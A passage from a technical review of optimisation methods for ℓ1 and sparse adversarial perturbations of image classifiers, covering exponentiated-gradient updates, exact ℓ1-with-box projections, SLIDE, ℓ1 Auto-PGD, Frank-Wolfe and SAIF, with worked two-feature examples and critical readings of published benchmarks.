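At first, the positive and negative parts partly cancel, so the perturbation is well inside the limit. The negative parts soon become negligible, and the remaining steps mostly move the budget from the first feature to the second until the prediction flips.

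In Kivinen and Warmuth's prediction problems, EG± did better than gradient descent when only a few inputs mattered and worse when nearly all mattered about equally. That makes EG± a plausible candidate for finding sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels.

However, the method needs U in advance, and the right value is unknown when searching for the smallest perturbation. A simple penalty can't replace U either. The 2d entries always sum to U, so penalising their sum changes nothing. Penalising the true norm, the sum of |uᵢ⁺ − uᵢ⁻|, couples the two parts, so the simple formula no longer works. Shao, Sivrikaya and Albayrak (2022), in *Optimistic Optimisation of Composite Objective with Exponentiated Update*, similarly complain that when a penalty replaces an explicit limit, the user has to tune U, and a guess that is too high or too low does harm.

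### An entropy for signed numbers

Suppose that we drop the division from EG±, and start both parts of every coordinate at β/2 for some small β. After several steps, one part is (β/2)e^G and the other is (β/2)e^(−G), where G is −η times the sum of the gradients so far, with the factor U absorbed into η. Their difference is

δᵢ = β sinh(G)

so the two parts are no longer necessary. One can store δᵢ itself and recover G as arcsinh(δᵢ/β). Ghai, Hazan and Singer (2019), in *Exponentiated Gradient Meets Gradient Descent*, arrive at this update from the other direction, by designing a convex function whose gradient is arcsinh(δᵢ/β). Near zero, this gradient is almost linear, so the method acts like gradient descent. For entries much larger than β, it is almost logarithmic, so the method acts like exponentiated gradient.

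Shao and colleagues use a similar function with a simpler formula. For each coordinate it is

φ(x) = (|x| + β) ln(|x|/β + 1) − |x|

Its derivative is sign(x) ln(|x|/β + 1), and its second derivative is 1/(|x| + β). Mirror descent with φ takes the step in the derivative and then converts back:

θᵢ = sign(δᵢ) ln(|δᵢ|/β + 1) − ηgᵢ

δᵢ ← sign(θᵢ) β(exp|θᵢ| − 1)

As long as the entry keeps its sign, this update is the same as multiplying |δᵢ| + β, instead of |δᵢ|, by an exponential of the gradient. If the step is large enough to change the sign of θᵢ, the entry passes through zero and changes sign too. Neither the entries nor their magnitudes have to sum to a fixed total.

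### What β does

When δᵢ = 0, plain exponentiated gradient multiplies zero by a factor, so the entry stays at zero. The new update multiplies β by the same factor and then subtracts β. If the step is small, this moves the entry to about −ηβgᵢ, as an ordinary gradient step with step size ηβ would. More generally, a small step changes any entry by about −η(|δᵢ| + β)gᵢ. For a given gradient, entries much smaller than β therefore all move by about the same amount, while entries much larger than β move roughly in proportion to their size.

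The choice of β affects which perturbation the search finds. In the two-feature example the gradient is constant, so from zero the search follows one path for each β, and η only determines how quickly it moves. The following table gives the point where each path crosses the decision boundary, with no penalty on the norm:

| β | δ at the decision boundary | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.234, 0.324) | 0.559 |
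| 0.01 | (0.149, 0.389) | 0.537 |
| 0.0001 | (0.056, 0.458) | 0.514 |

With a large β, the path is nearly that of gradient descent, which crosses the decision boundary at the ℓ2 minimum, (0.24, 0.32). With a small β, the path crosses closer to the ℓ1 minimum, (0, 0.5), because the second feature changes more at first and larger changes grow faster. But a small β also makes the search start slowly. For the same η, it needs about 30 times as many steps with β = 0.0001 as with β = 1.

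In their theorems, Shao and colleagues set β to 1/d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so β is about 0.0003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a twelfth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. Any change big enough to alter the stored image is therefore in the range where the update is mostly multiplicative. Their follow-up for non-convex losses, *Adaptive Stochastic Optimisation of Nonconvex Composite Objectives* (2022), uses the same β. With this β, the second derivative of φ at zero is d, which is large but finite, whereas the second derivative of the ordinary negative entropy is 1/x, which grows without limit near zero.

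### Adding a penalty

A composite objective is the sum of a complicated loss, which the method approximates by its gradient, and a simple penalty, which it handles exactly. For a sparse perturbation, the penalty is γ₁‖δ‖₁. The update computes θᵢ as before, and then finds the δᵢ that best balances the penalty against staying near the point just reached. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(|δᵢ|/β + 1) + ηγ₁ = |θᵢ|

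If |θᵢ| is at most ηγ₁, this has no positive solution and the best choice is δᵢ = 0. Otherwise, δᵢ has the sign of θᵢ and

|δᵢ| = β(exp(|θᵢ| − ηγ₁) − 1)

The penalty therefore subtracts a constant on the logarithmic scale. PDPGD's proximal operator for ℓ1 subtracts a constant from the size of each entry, which turned (0.05, 0.35) into (0, 0.25). With β = 0.01 and ηγ₁ = 0.5, the logarithmic version shrinks the same point to (0.026, 0.208), taking more from the large entry than PDPGD's operator does and less from the small one. Only entries below about 0.0065 become exactly zero.

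Entries at zero can also become nonzero again. When δᵢ = 0, |θᵢ| = η|gᵢ|, so the entry leaves zero exactly when |gᵢ| > γ₁. This matters because the penalty keeps setting entries to zero during the search, and an attack must be able to correct early mistakes.

In the two-feature example, take the margin as the loss, with γ₁ = 3.5, β = 0.01 and η = 1. The first feature's gradient has size 3, which is below γ₁, so that feature's change stays at zero. The second feature's gradient has size 4, so ln(1 + change/β) grows by 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 per iteration. The change is 0.064 after four iterations and 0.321 after seven. The eighth iteration would take it to 0.536, but the box constraint limits it to 0.5. The resulting perturbation, (0, 0.5), is the exact ℓ1 minimum.

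The sparsity in this example comes from the penalty. An ordinary gradient step followed by PDPGD's proximal operator would move the same feature, since the threshold for leaving zero is the same. The penalty weight γ₁ still needs tuning. If it is above 4, neither feature moves and the attack fails, while below 3 both move.

The elastic-net penalty adds a squared term, (γ₂/2)‖δ‖₂², which discourages very large changes to single pixels. The condition for an entry that stays away from zero becomes

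ln(|δᵢ|/β + 1) + ηγ₁ + ηγ₂|δᵢ| = |θᵢ|

The unknown is now both inside and outside a logarithm, so ordinary algebra can't isolate it. The Lambert function W can. For a positive number z, W(z) is the number that satisfies W(z) exp(W(z)) = z. Write b = ηγ₂. Taking exponentials of both sides and multiplying by bβ exp(bβ) gives

b(|δᵢ| + β) exp(b(|δᵢ| + β)) = bβ exp(bβ + |θᵢ| − ηγ₁)

The left side has the form that W inverts, so

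|δᵢ| = W(bβ exp(bβ + |θᵢ| − ηγ₁)) / b − β

W has no formula in elementary functions, but good approximations exist. With b = 1 and the other numbers as before, the point (0.05, 0.35) shrinks to (0.025, 0.174). The squared term barely affects the first entry but lowers the second by a further 0.034.

With the function that Ghai and colleagues use, the same calculation gives a closed-form solution for the ℓ1 penalty: |δᵢ| = β sinh(arcsinh(|yᵢ|/β) − ηγ₁) when the argument of sinh is positive, where y is the point before the penalty is applied. Shao and colleagues say that closed-form solutions are difficult to derive for this function, which is too pessimistic for the ℓ1 penalty but correct for the elastic net. The elastic net equation contains both a growing and a shrinking exponential, so it can no longer be solved with the Lambert function.

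Both penalties treat each coordinate separately, which makes the box constraint easy to add. Each coordinate requires minimising a convex function of one variable, so clipping the unconstrained minimiser to the valid interval gives the exact constrained solution.

Shao and colleagues also give a projection for a hard limit, ‖δ‖₁ ≤ D. If a point y is outside the limit, the nearest feasible point in their divergence has entries of size

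max((|yᵢ| + β)/z − β, 0)

with the signs of y. The procedure sorts the entries to find the number z that makes the sizes sum to D. For y = (0.2, 0.6), D = 0.5 and β = 0.01, z is about 1.58 and the projection is (0.123, 0.377). As β approaches zero, this becomes the simple rescaling of exponentiated gradient. With a positive β, it can set small entries to zero.

### Choosing the step size

Exponentiated gradient depends on the size of the gradient as well as its direction, so it has the same weakness as raw gradient steps. If η is large enough to make progress where the loss is nearly flat, the exponents near the decision boundary can reach the millions.

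Shao and colleagues address this by adapting the step size to the gradients so far. They guess each gradient in advance, usually taking the previous one as the guess, and add up the squares of the largest error in each guess. The step size is inversely proportional to the square root of this total. Without a penalty, multiplying the loss by ten makes the gradients ten times as large and the step size a tenth as large, so the exponents don't change. The update also uses the guess for the next gradient, a technique called optimism. The simplest form replaces the current gradient gₜ in the update with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁.

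To converge faster, the accelerated version computes each gradient at a running average of the points so far. The weights are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in Frank-Wolfe with its standard step size, but here the average only determines where to compute the gradient.

The algorithm has two versions. Mirror descent starts each update from the current point, while follow-the-regularised-leader chooses each point using the sum of all gradients and penalties so far.

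### Experiments

Shao and colleagues first tested their methods on simulated logistic regression with 10,000 weights, 99% of them zero, and limited the ℓ1 norm of the estimate. Over 20 trials of 10,000 iterations, their methods clearly outperformed AdaGrad and a related method, which shrink the step size for coordinates with large past gradients. When the limit equalled the true norm, they also slightly outperformed the update of Ghai and colleagues. When the limit was twice the true norm, the follow-the-regularised-leader version did almost as well as before, which addresses the sensitivity to U in EG±.

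Their test on images is closer to an adversarial attack. It comes from research on contrastive explanations, which account for a classifier's answer by finding two small sets of features. The pertinent negatives are changes that would alter the answer, so finding them is the same problem as finding a sparse adversarial perturbation. The pertinent positives are features of the image that are enough on their own to support the answer.

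The classifier was a ResNet20, a 20-layer network, with 91.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Shao and colleagues chose 100 correctly classified test images from each of the ten classes, 1,000 in total. To alter the answer, they solved

minimise max(margin at x + δ, −κ) + ½‖δ‖₁ + ¼‖δ‖₂²

with x + δ restricted to valid images. The constant κ, which is zero or more, sets how far past the decision boundary the search still gains by going. In the white-box runs, the algorithms had the exact gradient and started from δ = 0.

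They compared both versions of their accelerated algorithm with the same two versions using AdaGrad-style step sizes. The fifth method was FISTA, an accelerated proximal gradient method used in earlier work on contrastive explanations. FISTA chooses its step size by backtracking, which tries a step and shortens it if the loss does not fall enough, so it needs extra passes through the network.

In these runs, all five algorithms performed similarly at altering the answer, but the exponentiated update was clearly better than the AdaGrad-style methods at finding pertinent positives. On that task, FISTA converged faster for the first 100 iterations but then stopped making progress because backtracking had made its steps tiny. In separate black-box runs, where the algorithms estimated the gradient from the model's outputs, the exponentiated versions did better than the AdaGrad-style ones on both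 tasks when the estimates were noisy.

The white-box experiment shows that, for minimal perturbations, the exponentiated update works about as well as established alternatives, but it gives no reason to prefer that update when the exact gradient is available. The test is also limited because Shao and colleagues used one pair of penalty weights for all images, the largest that let FISTA change the answer on ten randomly chosen ones. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation would tune the weights for each image. The comparison also tracks only the whole objective, which combines the margin with the two norms. Two methods could reach the same value with perturbations of different sizes, and the results don't include the success rates or norms needed to tell them apart. The comparison includes no projected gradient attack and no dedicated minimum-norm attack such as Fast Minimum-Norm.

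Shao and colleagues don't explain why the two tasks gave different white-box results. One possible reason is that changing a classifier's answer usually takes a very small perturbation, so every method finds one quickly and a better update can't help much. Supporting an answer from a blank start requires building up much more of an image.

In *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) report that exponentiated gradient descent had higher success than projected gradient descent on five open language models. However, they re-implemented the projected gradient baseline themselves and added other components to the exponentiated update, so the update alone may not account for the difference.

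## Sparse perturbations under an ℓ1 limit

The three methods differ most under an ℓ1 limit. Under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, projected gradient descent and Frank-Wolfe take the same direction from the gradient. Under ℓ1, the corners of the ball are perturbations that change a single value by the full limit, and each Frank-Wolfe step moves directly toward one of them. A gradient step changes nearly every value, so the projection then removes most of the changes. Signed exponentiated gradient also changes every value at first, but the largest changes grow fastest and leave little of the limit for the rest.

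### Three paths to one corner

In the original two-feature example, the margin is 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, and the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that brings it to zero is (0, 0.5). With an ℓ1 limit of 0.5, this point is a corner of the feasible set and also minimizes the margin. Each method starts from zero. Projected gradient descent takes raw gradient steps with η = 0.05, Frank-Wolfe uses γ = 1, and signed exponentiated gradient uses η = 2 with a total U of 0.5.

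| Step | Projected gradient | Frank-Wolfe | Signed exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.150, 0.200) | (0, 0.5) | (0.134, 0.365) |
| 2 | (0.200, 0.300) | (0, 0.5) | (0.060, 0.440) |
| 3 | (0.175, 0.325) | (0, 0.5) | (0.024, 0.476) |
| 5 | (0.125, 0.375) | (0, 0.5) | (0.003, 0.497) |
| 10 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.00002, 0.49998) |

The first projected gradient step stays inside the ball. The second reaches (0.30, 0.40), whose entries sum to 0.70, so the projection subtracts 0.10 from each. From then on, every gradient step adds 0.15 to the first feature and 0.20 to the second, and the projection subtracts 0.175 from both. Each iteration therefore moves 0.025 from the first feature to the second, so the attack needs ten steps.

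Exponentiated gradient gets close much sooner but never quite arrives.

A linear loss is ideal for Frank-Wolfe because the linear approximation that its oracle minimises is exact, so the first point the oracle returns is the solution. But projected gradient descent would also reach the solution in one step with η = 0.5. The gradient step would reach (1.5, 2.0), and the projection would subtract 1.5 from each entry. Projected gradient descent takes ten steps in the table mostly because its step size is small.

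A curved loss can reverse the ranking. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from (0.1, 0.2), a point inside the ball. Projected gradient descent with η = 1 reaches that point in one step. Frank-Wolfe with γ = 1 goes to (0, 0.5), then to (0, −0.5), and keeps alternating between the two without ever changing the first feature. A smaller γ fixes this but takes more steps. Deep networks are somewhere between the linear and curved cases, since a linear approximation of the loss is usually good for very small perturbations and gets worse with distance.

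### Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball

Leave the box aside for now. To project a point u, introduce a multiplier λ for the norm limit. Each coordinate then has its own problem, which is to minimise ½(uᵢ − δᵢ)² + λ|δᵢ|. The solution is

δᵢ = sign(uᵢ) max(|uᵢ| − λ, 0)

So the projection lowers the size of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero. PDPGD's proximal operator for ℓ1 does the same thing, but there the penalty weight sets the amount. Here λ has to make the sizes sum to ε, and its value depends on which entries stay above zero. Sorting finds them:

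1. Sort the sizes |uᵢ| from largest to smallest and call them a₁, a₂ and so on.
2. For each k, compute λₖ = (a₁ + … + aₖ − ε)/k. Subtracting this amount from each of the k largest entries would bring their total to ε.
3. Find the largest k for which aₖ is greater than λₖ, and use that λₖ.

For sizes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, the three candidates for λ are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.167. The smallest size, 0.1, is below 0.167, so λ is 0.2 and the projected sizes are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

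Several groups have proposed this procedure, including Duchi and colleagues in 2008. *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao, 2010) notes that the sort takes time proportional to d log d and the rest takes time proportional to d. It avoids the full sort and achieves a worst-case time proportional to d, even with upper and lower bounds on each entry. *LP-decodable multipermutation codes* (2015), which uses the same projection for error-correcting codes, corrects some errors in an earlier algorithm. It also replaces sorting with repeated median-finding, which it reports is significantly faster.

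The projection is therefore fast even for very large inputs. *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted l1 Ball* (2020) reports about 8 milliseconds for a vector with ten million entries, about 37 times as many as an Inception V3 input has.

### SLIDE

Choosing the step direction is the harder part of projected gradient descent under an ℓ1 limit. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) set out to replace the steepest-descent direction for ℓ1, which changes only one value per iteration.

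Their alternative, Sparse ℓ1 Descent or SLIDE, changes every value whose gradient is among the largest, say the top 1%. On a CIFAR-10 image this is 31 of the 3,072 values. SLIDE moves each value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, then projects the result onto the ℓ1 ball. It ignores any value already at the edge of its valid range whose gradient points outwards.

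Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. With a suitable percentile, it reached a much higher cross-entropy than the one-value version of projected gradient descent or an ℓ1 Frank-Wolfe attack by Kang and colleagues.

They suspect that Frank-Wolfe did badly because its step size shrinks in proportion to 1/k, which overemphasises the early steps and may trap the search in a local optimum. This explanation can only apply to the path the search takes, because the standard step size gives the earliest corners the least weight in the final perturbation. A run with a constant step size would have tested the explanation, but they don't report one.

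### What the box changes

The usual ℓ1 limit on CIFAR-10 is about 12, while a single pixel value can change by at most 1. A corner of the ℓ1 ball would change one value by 12, so no corner is a valid image. Croce and Hein argue that earlier ℓ1 attacks were weak largely because they didn't properly account for the box, the set of images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. SLIDE and a later attack by Maini and colleagues both project onto the ball and then clip the result to the box.

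The exact projection is hardly more complicated. Let rᵢ be the room that a value has in the direction of uᵢ, which is 1 − xᵢ if uᵢ is positive and xᵢ if it is negative. The solution has the sign of uᵢ and the size

|δᵢ| = max(0, min(|uᵢ| − λ, rᵢ))

If clipping alone brings the total within the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ again has to make the sizes sum to ε. As λ grows, the sum decreases piecewise linearly, and its slope changes only where an entry leaves its upper bound, at λ = |uᵢ| − rᵢ, or reaches zero, at λ = |uᵢ|. Croce and Hein sort these 2d points and go through them in order until the sum reaches ε. This takes time proportional to d log d, as does projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone.

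Take the version of the two-feature example in which the second feature starts at 0.7 and can rise by only 0.3. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation that flips the answer has norm 0.567, so an attack with a limit of 0.6 should succeed. A gradient step with η = 0.2 from zero gives u = (0.6, 0.8):

| Projection | Result | ℓ1 norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
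| Exact | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | −0.1 |

More steps make the approximate version worse. Each step pushes the second feature further past its bound, and the ball projection then offsets part of the excess by reducing the first feature. The attack moves to (0.1, 0.3), where it uses only two-thirds of its limit and the margin has risen to 0.5. Even with η = 0.05, it stops at (0.25, 0.3) with a margin of 0.05.

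Croce and Hein prove that the approximate projection never has a larger ℓ1 norm than the exact one, and usually has a smaller one if clipping changes anything. The attack therefore misses part of the feasible set. In a simulation with random images, when steps changed fewer than 50 values, the approximate projection landed well inside the ball while the exact one stayed on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, and giving it the exact projection improved it slightly.

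### The true steepest direction is also the Frank-Wolfe oracle

The box constraint also changes the best direction. Croce and Hein minimise the linear approximation ⟨g, δ⟩ over the perturbations that satisfy both constraints. The solution is greedy: it changes the values in order of gradient magnitude, from largest to smallest, and moves each as far as its valid range allows until the total change reaches the ℓ1 limit. The last value may therefore move only part of the way.

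If pixel values are uniformly random, each can change by 0.5 on average, so a limit of 12 allows about 24 changes. The exact expected number is 24.7. The steepest direction therefore changes about 25 values instead of one, which gives some theoretical support to SLIDE's choice of 31.

The linear minimisation oracle in Frank-Wolfe has to solve exactly this problem. The usual one-value formula in papers is correct for the ℓ1 ball alone, but it returns an invalid image once the limit exceeds the available room. In the last example, the one-value oracle returns (0, 0.6), which clipping reduces to (0, 0.3), where the margin is 0.8. Further iterations don't help, since the oracle never changes the first feature. The greedy oracle raises the second feature by 0.3, spends the remaining 0.3 on the first, and succeeds in one step at (0.3, 0.3).

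The difference is much greater with a limit of 12, where the one-value oracle followed by clipping uses at most a twelfth of the limit at each corner it visits. A Frank-Wolfe attack at realistic ℓ1 limits needs the greedy version, which requires only a sort.

### ℓ1 Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein's ℓ1 Auto-PGD moves k values by equal amounts, as SLIDE does, but adapts k and uses the exact projection. They did not use the exact steepest direction because changing about 25 values at a time would make slow progress in a run of 100 steps. Instead, k starts at a fifth of all values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. Every 4% of the run, the attack counts the values changed by the best perturbation so far and sets k to that number divided by 1.5.

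The step size starts at ε and then depends on whether the perturbation is still getting sparser. If k has fallen by no more than 5% since the last checkpoint, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If k has fallen further, the step size returns to ε and the search restarts from its best point. The steps therefore go from broad to narrow over the run. By the end, k averages about 2ε, close to the theoretical value, although nothing in the method enforces this.

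The attack also lowers the limit as it runs, using 3ε for the first 30% of its iterations, 2ε for the next 30% and ε for the last 40%. Each time the limit drops, it projects onto the smaller set. The points with the highest loss tend to be on edges and other small faces of the feasible set, where they are hard to find, but they are in the interior of a larger ball.

Croce and Hein compared it with other attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images, 100 iterations and a limit of 12. They also ran SLIDE with five different sparsity levels. Here are the robust accuracies for four of the models:

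| Model | SLIDE, default | SLIDE, best of five levels | ℓ1 Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ1 attacks | 66.6% | 64.4% | 61.3% |
| Augustin and colleagues, ℓ2 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 37.1% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 14.2% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues, hidden gradients | 33.3% | 28.2% | 41.4% |

ℓ1 Auto-PGD beat every other attack on 11 of the 12 models. On those 11, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 5.6 points compared with SLIDE's default setting, and by 5.1 compared with the best of the five levels for each model. This is a bigger gain than the one or two points that Auto-PGD's step-size rule brought under ℓ∞, and tuning SLIDE's sparsity barely reduces it. The exception is a defence that hides its gradients. The gradient-free Square Attack brought that model down to 20.2%.

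The gain also appears on ImageNet, but its size varies between models. With an ℓ1 limit of 60, ℓ1 Auto-PGD lowered the robust accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained model to 6.3%, compared with 11.5% for SLIDE. On an ℓ2-trained model, the accuracies were 43.6% with ℓ1 Auto-PGD and 44.7% with SLIDE.

Sparsity matters even more in adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a model against ten-step SLIDE with its default sparsity, the model stayed robust to SLIDE, but its accuracy under ℓ1 Auto-PGD fell close to zero partway through training. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen overfitting at a fixed sparsity, and addressed it by drawing the sparsity percentile at random between 80% and 99.5% and taking 20 steps. Training with ten-step ℓ1 Auto-PGD avoided the drop and produced a model with 60.3% accuracy under the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the next most robust model. Croce and Hein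 suspect that perturbations of nearly constant sparsity leave much of the feasible set out of training, but say they have no final explanation.

### Frank-Wolfe at very small limits

Korotkova and Katrutsa view Frank-Wolfe more favourably in their December 2025 comparison. They ran it under an ℓ1 limit with the one-value oracle on three models: logistic regression for MNIST, and a ResNet-56 and a Vision Transformer (ViT) for CIFAR-10. They conclude that it reduces accuracy more than its competitors on all three, and that it is also faster than projected gradient descent on logistic regression and the ResNet-56.

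Their results for the two CIFAR-10 models, at the largest limit of 64/255, are:

| Attack | ResNet-56: accuracy | Values changed | Seconds | ViT: accuracy | Values changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | – | – | 97.28% | – | – |
| Projected gradient, 1 step | 94.26% | 2,937 | 0.162 | 97.28% | 35,752 | 0.52 |
| Frank-Wolfe, 1 step | 92.88% | 1 | 0.0013 | 97.23% | 1 | 0.38 |
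| Projected gradient, 10 steps | 94.19% | 2,957 | 1.305 | 97.28% | 36,940 | 4.04 |
| Frank-Wolfe, 10 steps | 92.08% | 2.78 | 0.0128 | 92.08% | 2.78 | 4.79 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum, 10 steps | 92.13% | 2.01 | 0.0128 | 97.22% | 1.63 | 3.89 |

The ten-step Frank-Wolfe row for the ViT almost certainly contains a copying error. Its accuracy and number of changed values are the same as the ResNet-56's at all four limits tested, and only the run time differs. Five steps of Frank-Wolfe left the ViT's accuracy at 97.21%, so a drop to 92.08% after five more would be extraordinary. Without that row, no ℓ1 attack lowered the ViT's accuracy by more than 0.07 points, so the ViT results give no basis for ranking the attacks.

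The limits are also tiny. The largest, 64/255 or about 0.25, is one forty-eighth of the usual 12 and lets an attack change a single value by a quarter of its range. About 92% of the ResNet-56's answers were still correct. These conditions are nearly perfect for the one-value oracle, because the network is close to linear over such a short distance and a corner of the ball is usually a valid image. The results are weak evidence of how the oracle would perform at a limit of 12, where no corner is valid.

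Projected gradient descent did so badly that its settings may have been poorly chosen. In the linear example, a large enough first step followed by projection lands on the same corner that Frank-Wolfe chooses. The same is true of any model if one value has a strictly larger gradient than the rest, so a one-step attack from zero could have matched Frank-Wolfe's 92.88%. Projected gradient descent instead changed nearly all of the image's 3,072 values by tiny amounts.

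Sign steps borrowed from ℓ∞ would have this effect. In the two-feature example, they end at (0.25, 0.25), where each projection subtracts the same amount from both features, so the margin stays at 0.25. Korotkova and Katrutsa don't give the step rule, so this explanation is only a guess.

They attribute the slow run times to the projection, but the fast gradient sign method does no projection and was about as slow. On the ResNet-56, it took 0.154 seconds, one step of projected gradient descent took 0.162, and one step of Frank-Wolfe took 0.0013. All three need one gradient, so the hundredfold gap must have another cause, perhaps that some attacks were run on one image at a time. On the ViT, whose input is 49 times as large, ten steps of projected gradient descent took less time than ten steps of Frank-Wolfe.

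Croce and Hein's timings are consistent with this. SLIDE took about 25 seconds to run 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18, and ℓ1 Auto-PGD, which uses an exact projection, took 27. Both come to about 0.0003 seconds per image per iteration, compared with 0.13 in the ResNet-56 results.

Frank-Wolfe does produce sparse perturbations. Each call to the one-value oracle adds at most one changed value, so ten steps can change at most ten values. Frank-Wolfe is a natural choice for an attacker who wants to change two or three values and can tolerate a low success rate.

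### Capping the change to each value

An ℓ1 limit allows large changes to a few values, but an attack may not need them. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat capped the change to any single value at c. The projection formula stays the same, except that min(rᵢ, c) replaces the room rᵢ.

They put this projection into ℓ1 Auto-PGD, SLIDE and the ℓ1 version of Fast Minimum-Norm, and attacked six ordinary models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The ℓ1 limit was 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and model, they looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate.

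That cap was never above 32/255. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success. The largest change shrank by a median of 80%, and effective support nearly tripled. Effective support is ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals the number of changed values if all the changes are the same size. The 97% is partly a result of the procedure, which rejects any cap that keeps less than 95% of the original success, so the tightness of the caps is more informative.

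ℓ1 Auto-PGD succeeded on 96.0% of the images that a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had classified correctly. Its success rate was 92.7% when each value could change by at most 16/255, a cap that forces an attack to change at least 64 values to reach the ℓ1 limit of 4.

A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of its ℓ1 limit. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with its limit set to the ℓ1 norm of the capped perturbation. On the ResNet-18, adding the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.306 to 0.063 and raised effective support from 37 to 90. Ordinary models therefore have many successful ℓ1 perturbations of about the same norm, not just sparse ones. This weakens the case for choosing a method because it goes to corners of the ℓ1 ball.

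The attack has to respect the cap throughout the search. Clipping a finished ℓ1 Auto-PGD perturbation to 16/255 gave a success rate of 46.7%, compared with 92.2% for the attack that projected at every step. For Fast Minimum-Norm, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. A minimum-norm perturbation barely crosses the decision boundary, so removing almost any part of it is likely to restore the right answer.

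Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap. On an ImageNet ViT, ℓ1 Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so even the strongest ℓ1 attack can evidently miss many successful perturbations within its limit in a single run of 100 steps. On a ResNet-50, using five runs instead of one reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

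Results varied more among models trained to resist attacks. On two models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, none of the caps tested kept 95% of ℓ1 Auto-PGD's success. This makes sense because such training teaches a model to withstand small changes to many values, so large changes work better.

### SAIF

Frank-Wolfe handles such a cap easily. The oracle again takes the values in order of gradient size, but changes each by at most c. If c is ε/k and the box doesn't interfere, it changes the top k values by equal amounts, which is SLIDE's direction. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) built the *SAIF* attack on almost the same idea, though they describe it differently.

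SAIF writes the perturbation as a product, δᵢ = sᵢpᵢ. The mask s has entries between 0 and 1 that sum to at most k, and each entry of p lies between −c and c. (They write ε for this bound.) Frank-Wolfe updates both at once:

1. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to s and p.
2. For the mask, the oracle sets the k entries with the most negative gradients to 1 and the others to 0. If fewer than k gradients are negative, it selects only those.
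3. For p, the oracle returns −c times the sign of the gradient, as under an ℓ∞ limit.
4. Move s and p towards these points by the same fraction, 1/(2ʳ√(t + 1)), where t is the iteration. The attack raises r until the loss improves, and never lowers it again.

The gradient for sᵢ is the ordinary gradient times pᵢ, and the gradient for pᵢ is the ordinary gradient times sᵢ. If both started at zero, neither could change, just as a purely multiplicative update can't change a value that starts at zero.

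Apart from the box constraint, SAIF searches the same set of perturbations as Shirian and colleagues, with an ℓ1 limit of kc. The sizes |sᵢpᵢ| are at most c and sum to at most kc, and any perturbation δ within those two limits can be written as such a product, with sᵢ = |δᵢ|/c. Because the mask's entries can be fractions, the limit on their sum doesn't by itself keep the number of changed values down to k.

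Imtiaz and colleagues tested their attack, SAIF, on 5,000 ImageNet images, each with 268,203 values, and counted a success only if the attack changed at most k of them. With k = 1,000 and each change capped at 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, SAIF's untargeted attacks succeeded on 89.0% of images for Inception V3 and 95.0% for ResNet-50. The closest competitor, GreedyFool, reached 40.5% and 74.7%. With k = 100 and a cap of 255, which allows any valid value, SAIF fooled Inception V3 on every image, while GreedyFool succeeded on 35.3%. With k = 10 and a cap of 100, SAIF never succeeded against Inception V3, while the best competitor succeeded on 4.7% of images.

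SAIF took about 15 seconds per image. GreedyFool took 1.7 seconds, but it needs a generator for each target model, and training one took more than seven days. Homotopy-Attack, the strongest competitor for targeted attacks on Inception V3, took 1,500 seconds.

Some of the baselines look unreliable. Homotopy-Attack succeeded on every Inception V3 image with k = 1,000 and a cap of 100, but failed on every ResNet-50 image at every setting, although ResNet-50 was the easier model for SAIF. This suggests a fault in the set-up more than a weakness in the method.

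Imtiaz and colleagues say Frank-Wolfe avoids the poor solutions that projection can cause, but their comparison can't establish this. Their only projected gradient baseline limits the number of changed values directly, which makes its feasible set non-convex, and they list it among the black-box attacks. A fair test would run ℓ1 Auto-PGD with the same gradients, an ℓ1 limit of kc and a cap of c, using the projection that already exists for this case.

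## What the convergence theorems promise

A convergence theorem gives an upper bound on the number of iterations a method needs to reach a given accuracy. If the loss is convex, the theorems for projected gradient descent, Frank-Wolfe and exponentiated gradient guarantee a loss close to the lowest possible. For a deep network, they guarantee only a nearly stationary point, from which no feasible direction lowers the loss much to first order. These guarantees are hard to compare because closeness to stationarity is measured differently for each method.

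Write f(δ) for the loss at x + δ, g for its gradient, and Δ for the difference between the loss at the start and the lowest feasible loss. Let D be the Euclidean diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between two of its points. The basic theorems assume that f is smooth with constant L, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. It follows that

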